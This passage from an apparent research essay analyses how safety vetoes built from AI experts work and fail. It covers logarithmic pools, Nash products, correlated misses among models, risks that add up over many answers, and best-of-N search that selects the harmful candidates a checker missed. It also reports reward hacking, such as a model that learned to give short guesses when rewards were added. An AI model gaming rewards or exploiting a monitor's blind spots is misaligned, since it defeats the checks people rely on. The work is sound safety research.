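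### What the correction does for accuracy

Chan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B. Each test combined one model's distributions under two different prompts, using ten candidates. They use "product" to mean the logarithmic pool with equal weights. Llama's percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Task | Better single prompt | Mixture | Logarithmic pool | Minimum |
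|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Following a data format (JSON) | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

Across all three models, the logarithmic pool scored higher than the mixture in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. It beat the better single prompt in only eight, none of them on multiple choice. The minimum, which has the stricter veto, beat the logarithmic pool in 11, often by less than a point.

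Averaging the experts' distributions over whole texts gives a mixture whose expected accuracy is the weighted average of the experts' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the best expert. The logarithmic pool, which multiplies the distributions, can do better if the experts share right answers but make different mistakes, because each expert then vetoes the others' mistakes.

These comparisons favour multiplication over averaging, but they don't isolate the benefit of the whole-text correction. On word sorting with Phi-4, moving from the token-level to the whole-text logarithmic pool raised accuracy from 26.2% to 28.5%. An earlier version of the paper reported that the same change lowered Llama's accuracy on this task from 43.2% to 40.9%, although the token-level figure was uncertain by six points either way.

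Loula and colleagues combined a model with programmed rules and found modest gains from adding the weights. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote database queries, blocking ungrammatical tokens gave 55.9% correct answers, and adding the weights raised this to 59.7%. The weights made no significant difference on a task that involved specifying a goal for a robot-style planner.

Chan and colleagues' samples came closer to the whole-text target as the number of candidates increased, with most of the improvement coming within the first 10 to 25. Closer samples were generally more accurate for the logarithmic pool and the minimum, but not for the mixture or the maximum. Ten candidates were not always enough. Phi-4 solved 15.4% of the mathematics problems with one prompt and 5.3% with the other, so an exact mixture should have solved about 10%, but the sampled mixture solved 3.9%.

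### When harm shows only late in a text

The weights change only after the experts start to disagree. If a harmful answer opens with several paragraphs of ordinary chemistry, a safety expert may not give any token a low value until near the end. By then, the token-level product can only choose among continuations of that opening. Sequential Monte Carlo can switch to a candidate that began differently, if one remains.

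Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give reason to doubt that an acceptable candidate will remain when a veto comes late. They studied a model raised to the fourth power, which is a product of four copies of itself, on competition mathematics problems. They started with 64 candidates, but the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, all the candidates descended from six distinct openings. If a veto is applied only at that point, every candidate may share the opening that led to the harm.

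The number of candidates needed depends on how well the program can predict where an opening leads. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse sequential Monte Carlo guided by such predictions. If the predictions stay reasonably accurate throughout and no single token changes the outlook too much, their guarantee requires the number of candidates to grow with the square of the text's length. They also prove that with imperfect predictions, any method that doesn't look ahead needs more candidates as texts get longer, though this minimum grows very slowly.

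*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that if errors can compound, the worst-case computation for any sampler grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$, where $T$ is the text's length and $\varepsilon$ bounds the prediction's error from one step to the next. For 300 tokens, this factor is about seven when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and about 190 million when it is 0.1. A safety expert that detects harm only when it appears gives poor predictions in this sense.

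Some harms may be visible only in the finished text, so that no expert gives any token a low value. Loula and colleagues' system can add checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as executing a partly written program, and multiply the results into the weights of the candidate texts. A harm detector could be one of these checks, and a score of zero from it would remove a candidate. But if the detector works only on complete texts, the method amounts to writing several answers and filtering them.

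The extra candidates slow generation. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per answer with one prompt and 1.93 seconds with the token-level combination of two prompts. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with ten candidates and 19.54 with 75. When two models have different vocabularies, Chan and colleagues' method works byte by byte, and ten candidates took between 76 and 155 seconds. That delay would be a serious drawback to using a safety expert from a different model family.

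Looking ahead can reduce the number of candidates. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) does this for rules that can be checked by a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the text once and moves between a fixed set of states. The method works out in advance which tokens leave the rule satisfiable, and can add a simple statistical model of how the text is likely to continue. It guarantees that the output satisfies the rule within any given length, and it gets close to the whole-text target with far fewer candidates. A finite automaton can check a limit on word length, but nobody has written one that recognises harmful advice.

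Developers can also do the extra computation during training. *Sharpen Without Search* trains a model to imitate its own whole-text power distribution, so that ordinary token-by-token generation already takes likely endings into account. Talwar and colleagues tried a similar approach and got much closer to the target distribution than sequential Monte Carlo did, but the gains in accuracy were noisy and depended on the model and task. None of these experiments measured how often harmful texts still get through, which would be a better test of a safety veto.

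## How does multiplying utilities give each party a veto?

A pool multiplies probabilities to define a distribution, while bargaining theory multiplies utilities to select a single option. Utilities are numbers that measure how much each party wants an outcome, and each factor in the product is one party's gain over having no agreement. An option that gives one party almost nothing therefore scores low, even if the others would gain a great deal.

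### The Nash product

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and have to agree on one. Each person's utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. These numbers have no natural unit or zero, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

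Nash put the zero at the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If party $i$ has utility $u_i(x)$ for option $x$ and utility $d_i$ without an agreement, the option's Nash product is

$$N(x)=\prod_i\bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr).$$

The Nash solution is the available option with the highest product. Suppose two parties have to choose between options X and Y.

| Option | First party's gain | Second party's gain | Sum | Product |
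|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0.01 | 20.01 | 0.2 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The sum favours X, but the product favours Y because it depends on ratios. Moving from X to Y divides the first party's gain by about 7 but multiplies the second party's by 300, so the product rises by a factor of 45. This gives the second party a soft veto over X. The veto would be hard if the second party gained exactly nothing from X, because X's product would then be zero however much the first party gained.

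Changing one party's unit doesn't change which option has the larger product. If all of the second party's utilities are a thousand times larger, its gains become 10 and 3,000, and the products become 200 and 9,000. Y's product is still 45 times X's. The sums, however, become 30 and 3,003, so the sum now favours Y as well. Using a sum therefore requires a way to compare the parties' units, which their preferences don't provide.

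Selecting the option with the higher product also differs from sampling. Sampling after rescaling the two products into probabilities would draw X about 2% of the time, whereas selection would never choose X. But if X's product were slightly higher than Y's, selection would choose X every time.

Unlike probabilities, gains in utility have no ceiling, so a large gain for one party can make up for a tiny gain for another.

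### Nash's axioms

Nash derived the product from a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- **Efficiency.** The parties never settle on an option if another would be better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the parties would leave the set of possible gains unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.
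- **Invariance.** The choice doesn't depend on the units or zero points of the utility functions.

Nash built the last condition into the definition of utility, while modern accounts such as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) list it as a separate axiom. Nash also assumed that the parties can agree to a lottery, that the possible gains are bounded, and that both parties could gain from some agreement.

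The proof starts by choosing units so that the option with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available option can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of the highest-product one, and the lottery's product would be above 1.

The available options all lie within a larger, symmetric set in which the parties' gains never sum to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the solution for this larger set to give each party a gain of 1. Removing the unavailable options doesn't change that solution, so it also solves the original problem.

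Nash's example is a trade between Bill, who owns five small items, and Jack, who owns four. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. Several other trades reach the highest possible total, which is 18. In one of them Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4, while in another Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. The sum ranks these two trades equally, although Jack would refuse the second.

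Economists have long disputed the independence axiom. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Kensei Nakamura (2025) explains that removing options can change the parties' bargaining power, which the axiom doesn't account for. Suppose two parties can divide 10 units of gain in any way, and the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If a new rule prevents the second party from getting more than 5, the Nash solution still gives them 5 each.

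The main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides each party's gain by the most that party could get, and makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible. Under the new rule, it would give the first party 6.7 and the second 3.3, two thirds of each party's maximum. It also gives each party a veto, because an option that gives one party nothing has a smallest share of zero. The veto therefore doesn't depend on accepting Nash's disputed axiom.

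### When the veto fails

In the example, Y's product is 45 times X's, so X wins if the first party's gain from X rises from 20 to more than 900. At 1,000, X's product is 10 and Y's is 9, although the second party still gains only 0.01 from X. A change of units would also have raised the first party's gain from Y, so the first party either prefers X much more strongly than before or is exaggerating its preference. Nash's model excludes exaggeration by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences.

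A limit on utilities restores some protection. Suppose there are $n$ parties and none can gain more than $M$. An option that gives one party a gain of $\varepsilon$ has a product of at most $\varepsilon M^{n-1}$, so it loses to an option that gives everyone $g$ whenever

$$\varepsilon M^{n-1}<g^n.$$

With two parties, a maximum gain of 20 and an alternative that gives everyone 3, multiplying utilities rules out any option that gives either party less than 0.45. With ten parties, it rules out only options that give someone less than about one ten-millionth. Large gains for the other nine can outweigh one party's very small gain, much as high probabilities from several experts can outweigh a low probability from another in a plain product.

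The veto also depends on the disagreement point. If the second party's disagreement value falls by 1, its gains rise to 1.01 from X and 4 from Y. X then has the higher product, 20.2 to 12. The second party still prefers Y as strongly as before, but it now has more to lose if talks fail. Anyone who can make failed talks worse for a party can therefore weaken its veto. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which the parties can make threats.

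Lowering everyone's disagreement value makes the product behave more like the sum. If two parties' gains are $a$ and $b$ and both disagreement values fall by $D$, the product becomes

$$(a+D)(b+D)=ab+D(a+b)+D^2.$$

The last term is the same for every option, so when $D$ is large, the ranking depends mostly on the sum $a+b$. In the example, X ranks above Y once $D$ is above about 0.63.

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) apply the rule to a whole society. They prove that the Nash social welfare function is the only one that meets their criteria for a reasonable social choice. They measure gains from an "origin", which is one of the worst states for every individual, so no option can leave anyone with a negative gain. But if the origin is far worse than any realistic option, no realistic gain is close to zero, and the veto has little effect.

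Negative gains cause a different failure. If an option would leave both parties 3 worse off than at the disagreement point, its product is 9, the same as Y's, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. If it would leave them each 4 worse off, the product is 16 and the option beats Y. Someone therefore has to remove every option below the disagreement point before multiplying. This filter is a hard veto, and like the cut-offs in text generation, it is a separate step from the multiplication.

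The Nash product provides a dependable veto only if utilities have a limit, the parties agree on the disagreement point, and no option leaves anyone below it. At least one option must also leave everyone better off than at the disagreement point. Otherwise, every remaining option has a product of zero and the rule can't choose between them.

### Geometric rationality

The researcher Scott Garrabrant has built a broader theory around the Nash product, called geometric rationality. It starts from a familiar thought experiment in which someone chooses for a group without knowing which member they will be. A utilitarian in this position would maximise the average of the members' expected utilities. Garrabrant would instead maximise the average of their logarithms,

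$$\sum_i w_i\log \mathrm{E}[U_i],$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of being member $i$ and $U_i$ is that member's utility, measured from an agreed zero. This is the same as maximising a weighted geometric mean of the expected utilities. With equal weights, it selects the Nash solution.

Part of Garrabrant's argument for this rule is that it reconciles two views of fairness. Utilitarians maximise the average utility and egalitarians maximise the lowest, but both need a common scale for different people's utilities. If we choose units so that everyone gets exactly 1 from the Nash solution, no option has an average above 1, for the same reason as in Nash's proof. No option can then give everyone more than 1, so in these units the Nash solution maximises both the average and the lowest utility.

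Kelly betting uses the same logarithm. A Kelly bettor stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. With a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet, that amount is a fifth of the bettor's wealth. Staking everything would give the highest expected wealth, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the 40% chance of losing it all vetoes that choice. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* notes that Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money in the long run, and suggests that natural selection might therefore favour geometric rationality. Garrabrant presents this as a weak argument.

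The bargaining parties can also be parts of a single agent, like the subagents that Lee, Kondor and Ngo study. In one of Garrabrant's examples, two thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The agent might face any of five situations, and time spent working does five times as much good in situation 5 as in situation 1. The share of time the agent spends working depends on whether a single part wants games across all five situations or a separate part wants them in each one.

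| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part wants games overall | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A separate part wants games in each situation | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

The parts that want games have a total weight of one third in both rows. In the second row, working all the time in any one situation would give that situation's part nothing and make the whole product zero. The protection the veto gives therefore depends on how the parties are divided, just as the veto in a logarithmic pool depends on how the outcomes are divided.

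### Why the product recommends lotteries

Suppose two people want an item that cannot be shared. Giving it to either of them produces gains of 1 and 0, whose product is zero. A coin flip gives each an expected gain of one half, and the product is one quarter. The Nash product therefore ranks the coin flip above both of its possible outcomes. Geometric rationality does the same, because it averages over a lottery's outcomes before taking logarithms.

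Lotteries also change the answer to the example with X and Y. If the parties choose X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise, the product of their expected gains is

$$(3+17p)(3-2.99p).$$

This is highest when $p$ is about 0.41, where it reaches 17.7, nearly twice the product for Y alone. Parties who can agree to lotteries would therefore end up with X 41% of the time. The figure is about the same if X gives the second party exactly nothing. The veto protects a party's expected gain, so a lottery can include even an option under a hard veto. This would be a serious gap if X were a harm that a safety rule was meant to exclude.

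### The objection from expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational choice under uncertainty and showed that anyone who follows them acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. The expected utility of a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than both. An agent that strictly prefers the coin flip to both outcomes therefore violates the axioms.

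Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, applies this objection to an arbitrator who uses the Nash product to award an indivisible item. The usual defence is that a coin flip is fair. Peitler replies that this intuition may rest on other reasons for flipping a coin. People may value being treated equally in public, so they should imagine a secret flip. Flipping a coin is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring one side. None of these reasons requires an unbiased arbitrator to prefer a secret coin flip to both of its outcomes.

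Peitler's alternative rescales each party's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the party's best option is 1, then maximises the sum. In the example, X then scores 1.003 and Y scores 1.15, so avoiding X doesn't require multiplication. But the rule gives neither party a veto. Suppose one option gives the parties rescaled gains of 1 and 0, another 0 and 1, and a compromise 0.4 each. The compromise is the only option with a product above zero, but it has the lowest sum.

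A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi makes the objection more general. If a group and all its members follow the axioms, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The forum commenter Closed Limelike Curves concludes that the product may be a useful decision rule for a group but does not describe the group's preferences. Garrabrant responds by asking why an individual can have preferences if a couple cannot. Johannes Treutlein points out that the theorem doesn't determine how to compare different people's utilities.

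Garrabrant accepts that geometric rationality violates the axioms and rejects one of them, independence. This axiom requires that if someone prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both doesn't reverse the preference. Garrabrant's counterexample is a married couple. Alice would like to move to Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. The following utilities fit the story.

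| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible (80%), otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| California if possible (80%), otherwise Boston | 2 | 16.8 | 33.6 |

California is worth 2 to Alice and 20 to Bob. Without the chance of a job offer, the couple chooses Boston. With it, they make Atlanta their second choice, because Bob already expects to do well and it is fair to give Alice her way if the offer falls through.

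The standard criticism is that someone could exploit such a couple. Once they learn there is no offer, they can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, and they previously preferred Boston, so a trader might charge them a small fee to switch back. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse to pay, because they would still follow the plan they made before hearing the news. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

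This reply works only if Bob can be relied on to keep to the plan even though he would now be happier in Boston. It also makes the couple's choice depend on an opportunity that no longer exists. Both might prefer that Bob pay Alice to agree to Boston, but Garrabrant assumes that no such payment is practical.

The group can keep independence and still veto particular outcomes by taking the logarithm of each party's actual gain in every outcome, adding the logarithms together, and averaging the totals over the lottery. Any chance of a zero gain for anyone would make the average minus infinity, so the group would reject any lottery that included such an outcome. However, the group may also reject a lottery that every member prefers. For example, if a coin flip decides which of two parties gains 20 and which gains 0.01, each has an expected gain of about 10. Both would prefer the flip to a certain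 gain of 3 each, but the rule would choose the certain gain.

### Which compromises do people prefer?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether the product or the sum better matches people's judgements. They asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health policies that would affect three equally large groups. Depending on the question, the policies would reduce waiting times, travel times or costs, or add years of life. In the main test, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units, as in the example below.

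| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The four conditions had 102 participants each and differed in the charts that accompanied the numbers. One chart showed each policy's sum as an area, and another showed its product as a volume. Each condition produced 216 responses to questions on which the two rules disagreed.

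| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would give each option about 33%. Participants chose the product's option most often in every condition, even with the area chart, which should have favored the sum's option. The result without charts is less reliable, because when both rules gave the same answer, those participants chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 64% to 76% in the other conditions.

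To test whether people preferred the product to the sum only because they dislike inequality, Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and with a rule that maximises the smallest benefit. When the rules disagreed, participants preferred the product's option to either rival's, whatever the size of the inequality penalty. GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when the product and the sum agreed in the main test, GPT-4 chose their shared answer more often than chance in only one of the four conditions.

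In some settings, the product and the sum seldom disagree. They gave different answers in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios in the main test (about 0.8%), although the share rose to 17% when benefits could take any value from 1 to 101. In a large collection of moral dilemmas, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%.

These results support balanced compromises more than vetoes. Moore and colleagues kept every benefit at 1 or above, so no group's benefit could make the product zero. Participants never had to decide whether one group should be able to block a policy that would greatly benefit the other two.

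## Why can a strong-looking veto still let harm through?

A veto can fail even when a safe alternative exists and no other expert dilutes or outvotes the veto. The experts may all miss the same harm, or a tiny risk per answer may add up over many answers. A system that searches for the highest-scoring answer may also find one that the vetoing expert has wrongly approved.

### When every expert misses the same harm

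Suppose three safety experts can each veto an answer, and each misses 10% of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful answers get through, but if they all miss the same ones, 10% get through, as many as with a single expert.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. For two experts with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance of a shared miss as

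$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Two experts that each miss 10% will both miss 1% if $\rho$ is zero, 3.7% if it is 0.3 and 10% if it is one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with three or more experts, the correlations between pairs are not enough to work out how often all of them fail. If three experts each miss 10% of harms and every pair is uncorrelated, the share of harms that all three miss could be 0.1%, zero, or as high as 1%. It reaches 1% if the third expert misses every harm that the other two both miss.

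Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

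For a veto, it matters more how often every model is wrong at once, and three tests from 2026 provide that figure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Chen tested models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used multiple-choice legal questions.

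| Test | Models | Every model wrong | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 5.1% | under 0.1%, if errors were independent |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 5.2% | 2.1%, from the average correlation between pairs |
| Colombian law | 15 | 1.6% | no prediction given |

Kohli calculates that the nine judges carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that adding more judges like them could never raise this above 2.6. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be on questions without a clear answer. Chen's figure is about 2.5 times the prediction, but it rests on only 17 problems, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4.

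The legal test also gives a reason to prefer a veto to a majority vote. The majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With a veto, a single expert can block a harm that the others miss, instead of being outvoted, but there are also more false alarms.

Gorbett and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a pair of safety filters. They had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. This happened 13.3% of the time with the models' text answers and 9.1% of the time with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The rate was lower with probes because they made fewer errors, not because their errors were more independent.

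None of these tests involved harmful content, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety experts miss the same harms. Implicit hate speech may be one such harm, since both the DExperts anti-expert and the automatic scorer handled it poorly.

The usual remedy is to vary the experts' training, and it has helped a little. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. The study used groups of five reward models to choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each choice with a summary from the original system. The choice won 90% of the time when the five models had separate pretraining runs, each on a different sample of the data. That fell to 87.3% when they differed only in the final stage of training, and to 85.3% with a single reward model.

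Using models from different families may help less than it seems. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that combining more scorers brings the result closer to the ideal if the scorers are unbiased, but that a flaw they all share remains however many are combined.

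Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Both models judge a statement and its opposite separately, and if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method found between 30% and 78% of the errors that the models' text answers shared. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

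### How small risks add up

If each answer has an independent 0.001 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

If a veto leaves each answer with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% in 1,000 answers and more than 99.99% in 10,000. A test of 1,000 answers would have a 37% chance of finding no harm, and that clean result would show with 95% confidence only that the risk per answer is below about 0.3%.

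Risk can also vary widely between requests when the average is 0.001. Every request might carry the same small risk, or one request in a thousand might always produce harm. In the second case, anyone who finds that request can get the harmful answer every time. Even a low-risk request becomes dangerous if someone can send it thousands of times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces a particular harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, and they use this pattern to forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they tested.

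A developer could set a limit on risk for the whole deployment. If each of $n$ answers has a risk of at most $p$, the chance of any harm is at most $np$, whether or not the answers are independent. Keeping this bound below 1% over a million answers requires a risk of about $10^{-8}$ per answer. For a logarithmic pool of two equally weighted experts, the upper limit $\varepsilon^w/Z$ guarantees a risk that low only if the vetoing expert gives harm a probability of $10^{-16}$ or less. That is below the floor of about $2\times10^{-14}$ calculated earlier for a single token from a softmax.

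Alternatively, the system could add up the estimated risk of its answers and stop when the total reaches the limit. This would work only if the estimates were accurate, and if the experts all missed the same harms, the total would leave those harms out. A developer could use Jones and colleagues' forecasts to tell when a limit is likely to be broken, but there seems to be no published test of a limit enforced across a whole deployment.

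### Why searching finds the veto's mistakes

Many systems generate several candidate answers and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Suppose 20% of a model's candidates are harmful, and these look more helpful than the safe ones because they give users everything they asked for. A safety expert blocks 90% of the harmful candidates and none of the safe ones, and the system returns whichever remaining candidate looks most helpful.

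1. Each candidate has a 2% chance of being harmful and getting past the expert (0.2 × 0.1).
2. The chance that at least one such candidate exists is 18% with ten candidates and 87% with 100.
3. Whenever one exists, the system returns a harmful answer, because it looks more helpful than any safe one.

The expert's miss rate stays at 10%, but a harmful candidate it misses is much more likely to reach the user because of the search. If the system instead chose at random among the candidates that the expert allowed, the answer would be harmful 2.4% of the time, no matter how many candidates there were. Over 100 answers, the chance of at least one harmful answer would still be about 92%.

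The same thing happens with soft vetoes. A candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, so the candidate with the highest score tends to be one whose error is positive. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the average of $J$ scorers whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. If large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve and the scorers have no constant bias, the average overstates the quality of the best of $K$ candidates by at most

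$$\sqrt{2v\log K},\qquad v=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, using five scorers instead of one lowers this limit by about 23%. Going from ten candidates to 100 raises it by 41%, which more than cancels the benefit. Checking whether the scorers disagree can't detect a shared error either, because if they all overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that much better.

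*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a hard veto on a simulated robot. The robot's model proposed several movements, and a checking program predicted the result of each. The program removed every movement it predicted would break a safety rule, then chose the remaining movement that made the most progress on the task. Khattar and colleagues added random errors, typically about 10 centimetres, to the program's predicted object positions.

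As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions in which the program chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 to 161. All of these movements had passed the veto. Part of the increase may be because the program makes more choices when it has more candidates, since it is less likely to reject them all.

In a broader test that combined safety and progress into one score, searching 75 candidates instead of one reduced the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 9.1%, averaged over three kinds of checking error. With a perfect checker, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit.

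### Does taking the minimum help?

One badly wrong scorer can make the average of several scores high, but the minimum is high only if every scorer approves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found some support for using the minimum in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five small reward models and used a much larger one in place of human judgement. To imitate disagreement between people, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong.

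They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. As the number of candidates grew, quality eventually fell when they used the average score, but not when they used the minimum. When all the labels were correct, quality did not fall with the average either. When they used the scores to train a language model, the minimum reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

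Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found little difference between the rules. The average was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Even their most varied reward models shared mistakes that training then exploited. For example, when they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. The minimum can't correct this, because every reward model gives the lists higher scores.

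Later work has not settled the question. Afrin and Shihab used five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Ranking answers by their minimum score gave a correct choice on 10.8% of the problems, and ranking them by their average score did so on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The test had little power to distinguish the two rules because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

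### Building the veto into training

Training can also combine rewards for several goals by multiplication. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) converts each reward into the logarithm of the probability that the answer is "good" on that goal, then adds the logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. An answer 5 points above the standard for helpfulness and 5 below it for harmlessness gets a total of −5.0, while one at both standards gets −1.4. Adding the original rewards, measured from those standards, would give both answers zero.

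Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* how adding rewards can fail. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When they added the rewards, the model learned to give short guesses and solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58.1%, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

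They prove that, in a simplified setting, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for satisfying just one of them will end up favouring the easier one. A product of rewards that are either zero or one gives no such credit, so the proof does not apply to it. But the product also gives nothing for a correct answer that is too long, which Li and colleagues' rule still rewards.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests a veto more directly. By examining 205 failures, the researchers found that training an image model on a preference score had taught it to produce photographic images when the user had asked for another style and to add garbled text. They built a detector for each fault. If a detector found a fault, the veto cancelled any positive preference score, but avoiding the fault added nothing to an image's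 score.

A model trained with this veto beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons judged by another AI model. When the researchers instead added a reward for passing the detectors, the figure was 52.6%, so the veto was the better way to use them. But training without any detectors did just as well, at 64.2%. The detectors also covered only faults that people had already noticed.

### Sampling instead of maximising

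The trouble comes from always taking the top score, so one response is to choose at random while favoring higher scores. A common method draws a candidate $y$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r(y))$, where $r(y)$ is its score. When $\beta$ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the method approaches best-of-N. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) point out in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that this approximates sampling from a weighted product of two experts, one being the model that writes the candidates and the other derived from the score.

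Selecting too weakly wastes information in the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which best-of-N first improves and then gets worse as candidates are added. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. A developer who can measure true quality on some examples can therefore search for the best selection strength.

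Khattar and colleagues tried softer selection on the robot with 75 candidates. The table gives the share of attempts that broke a safety rule.

| Error in the checking program | Highest score | Softer selection |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 9.8% | 8.2% |

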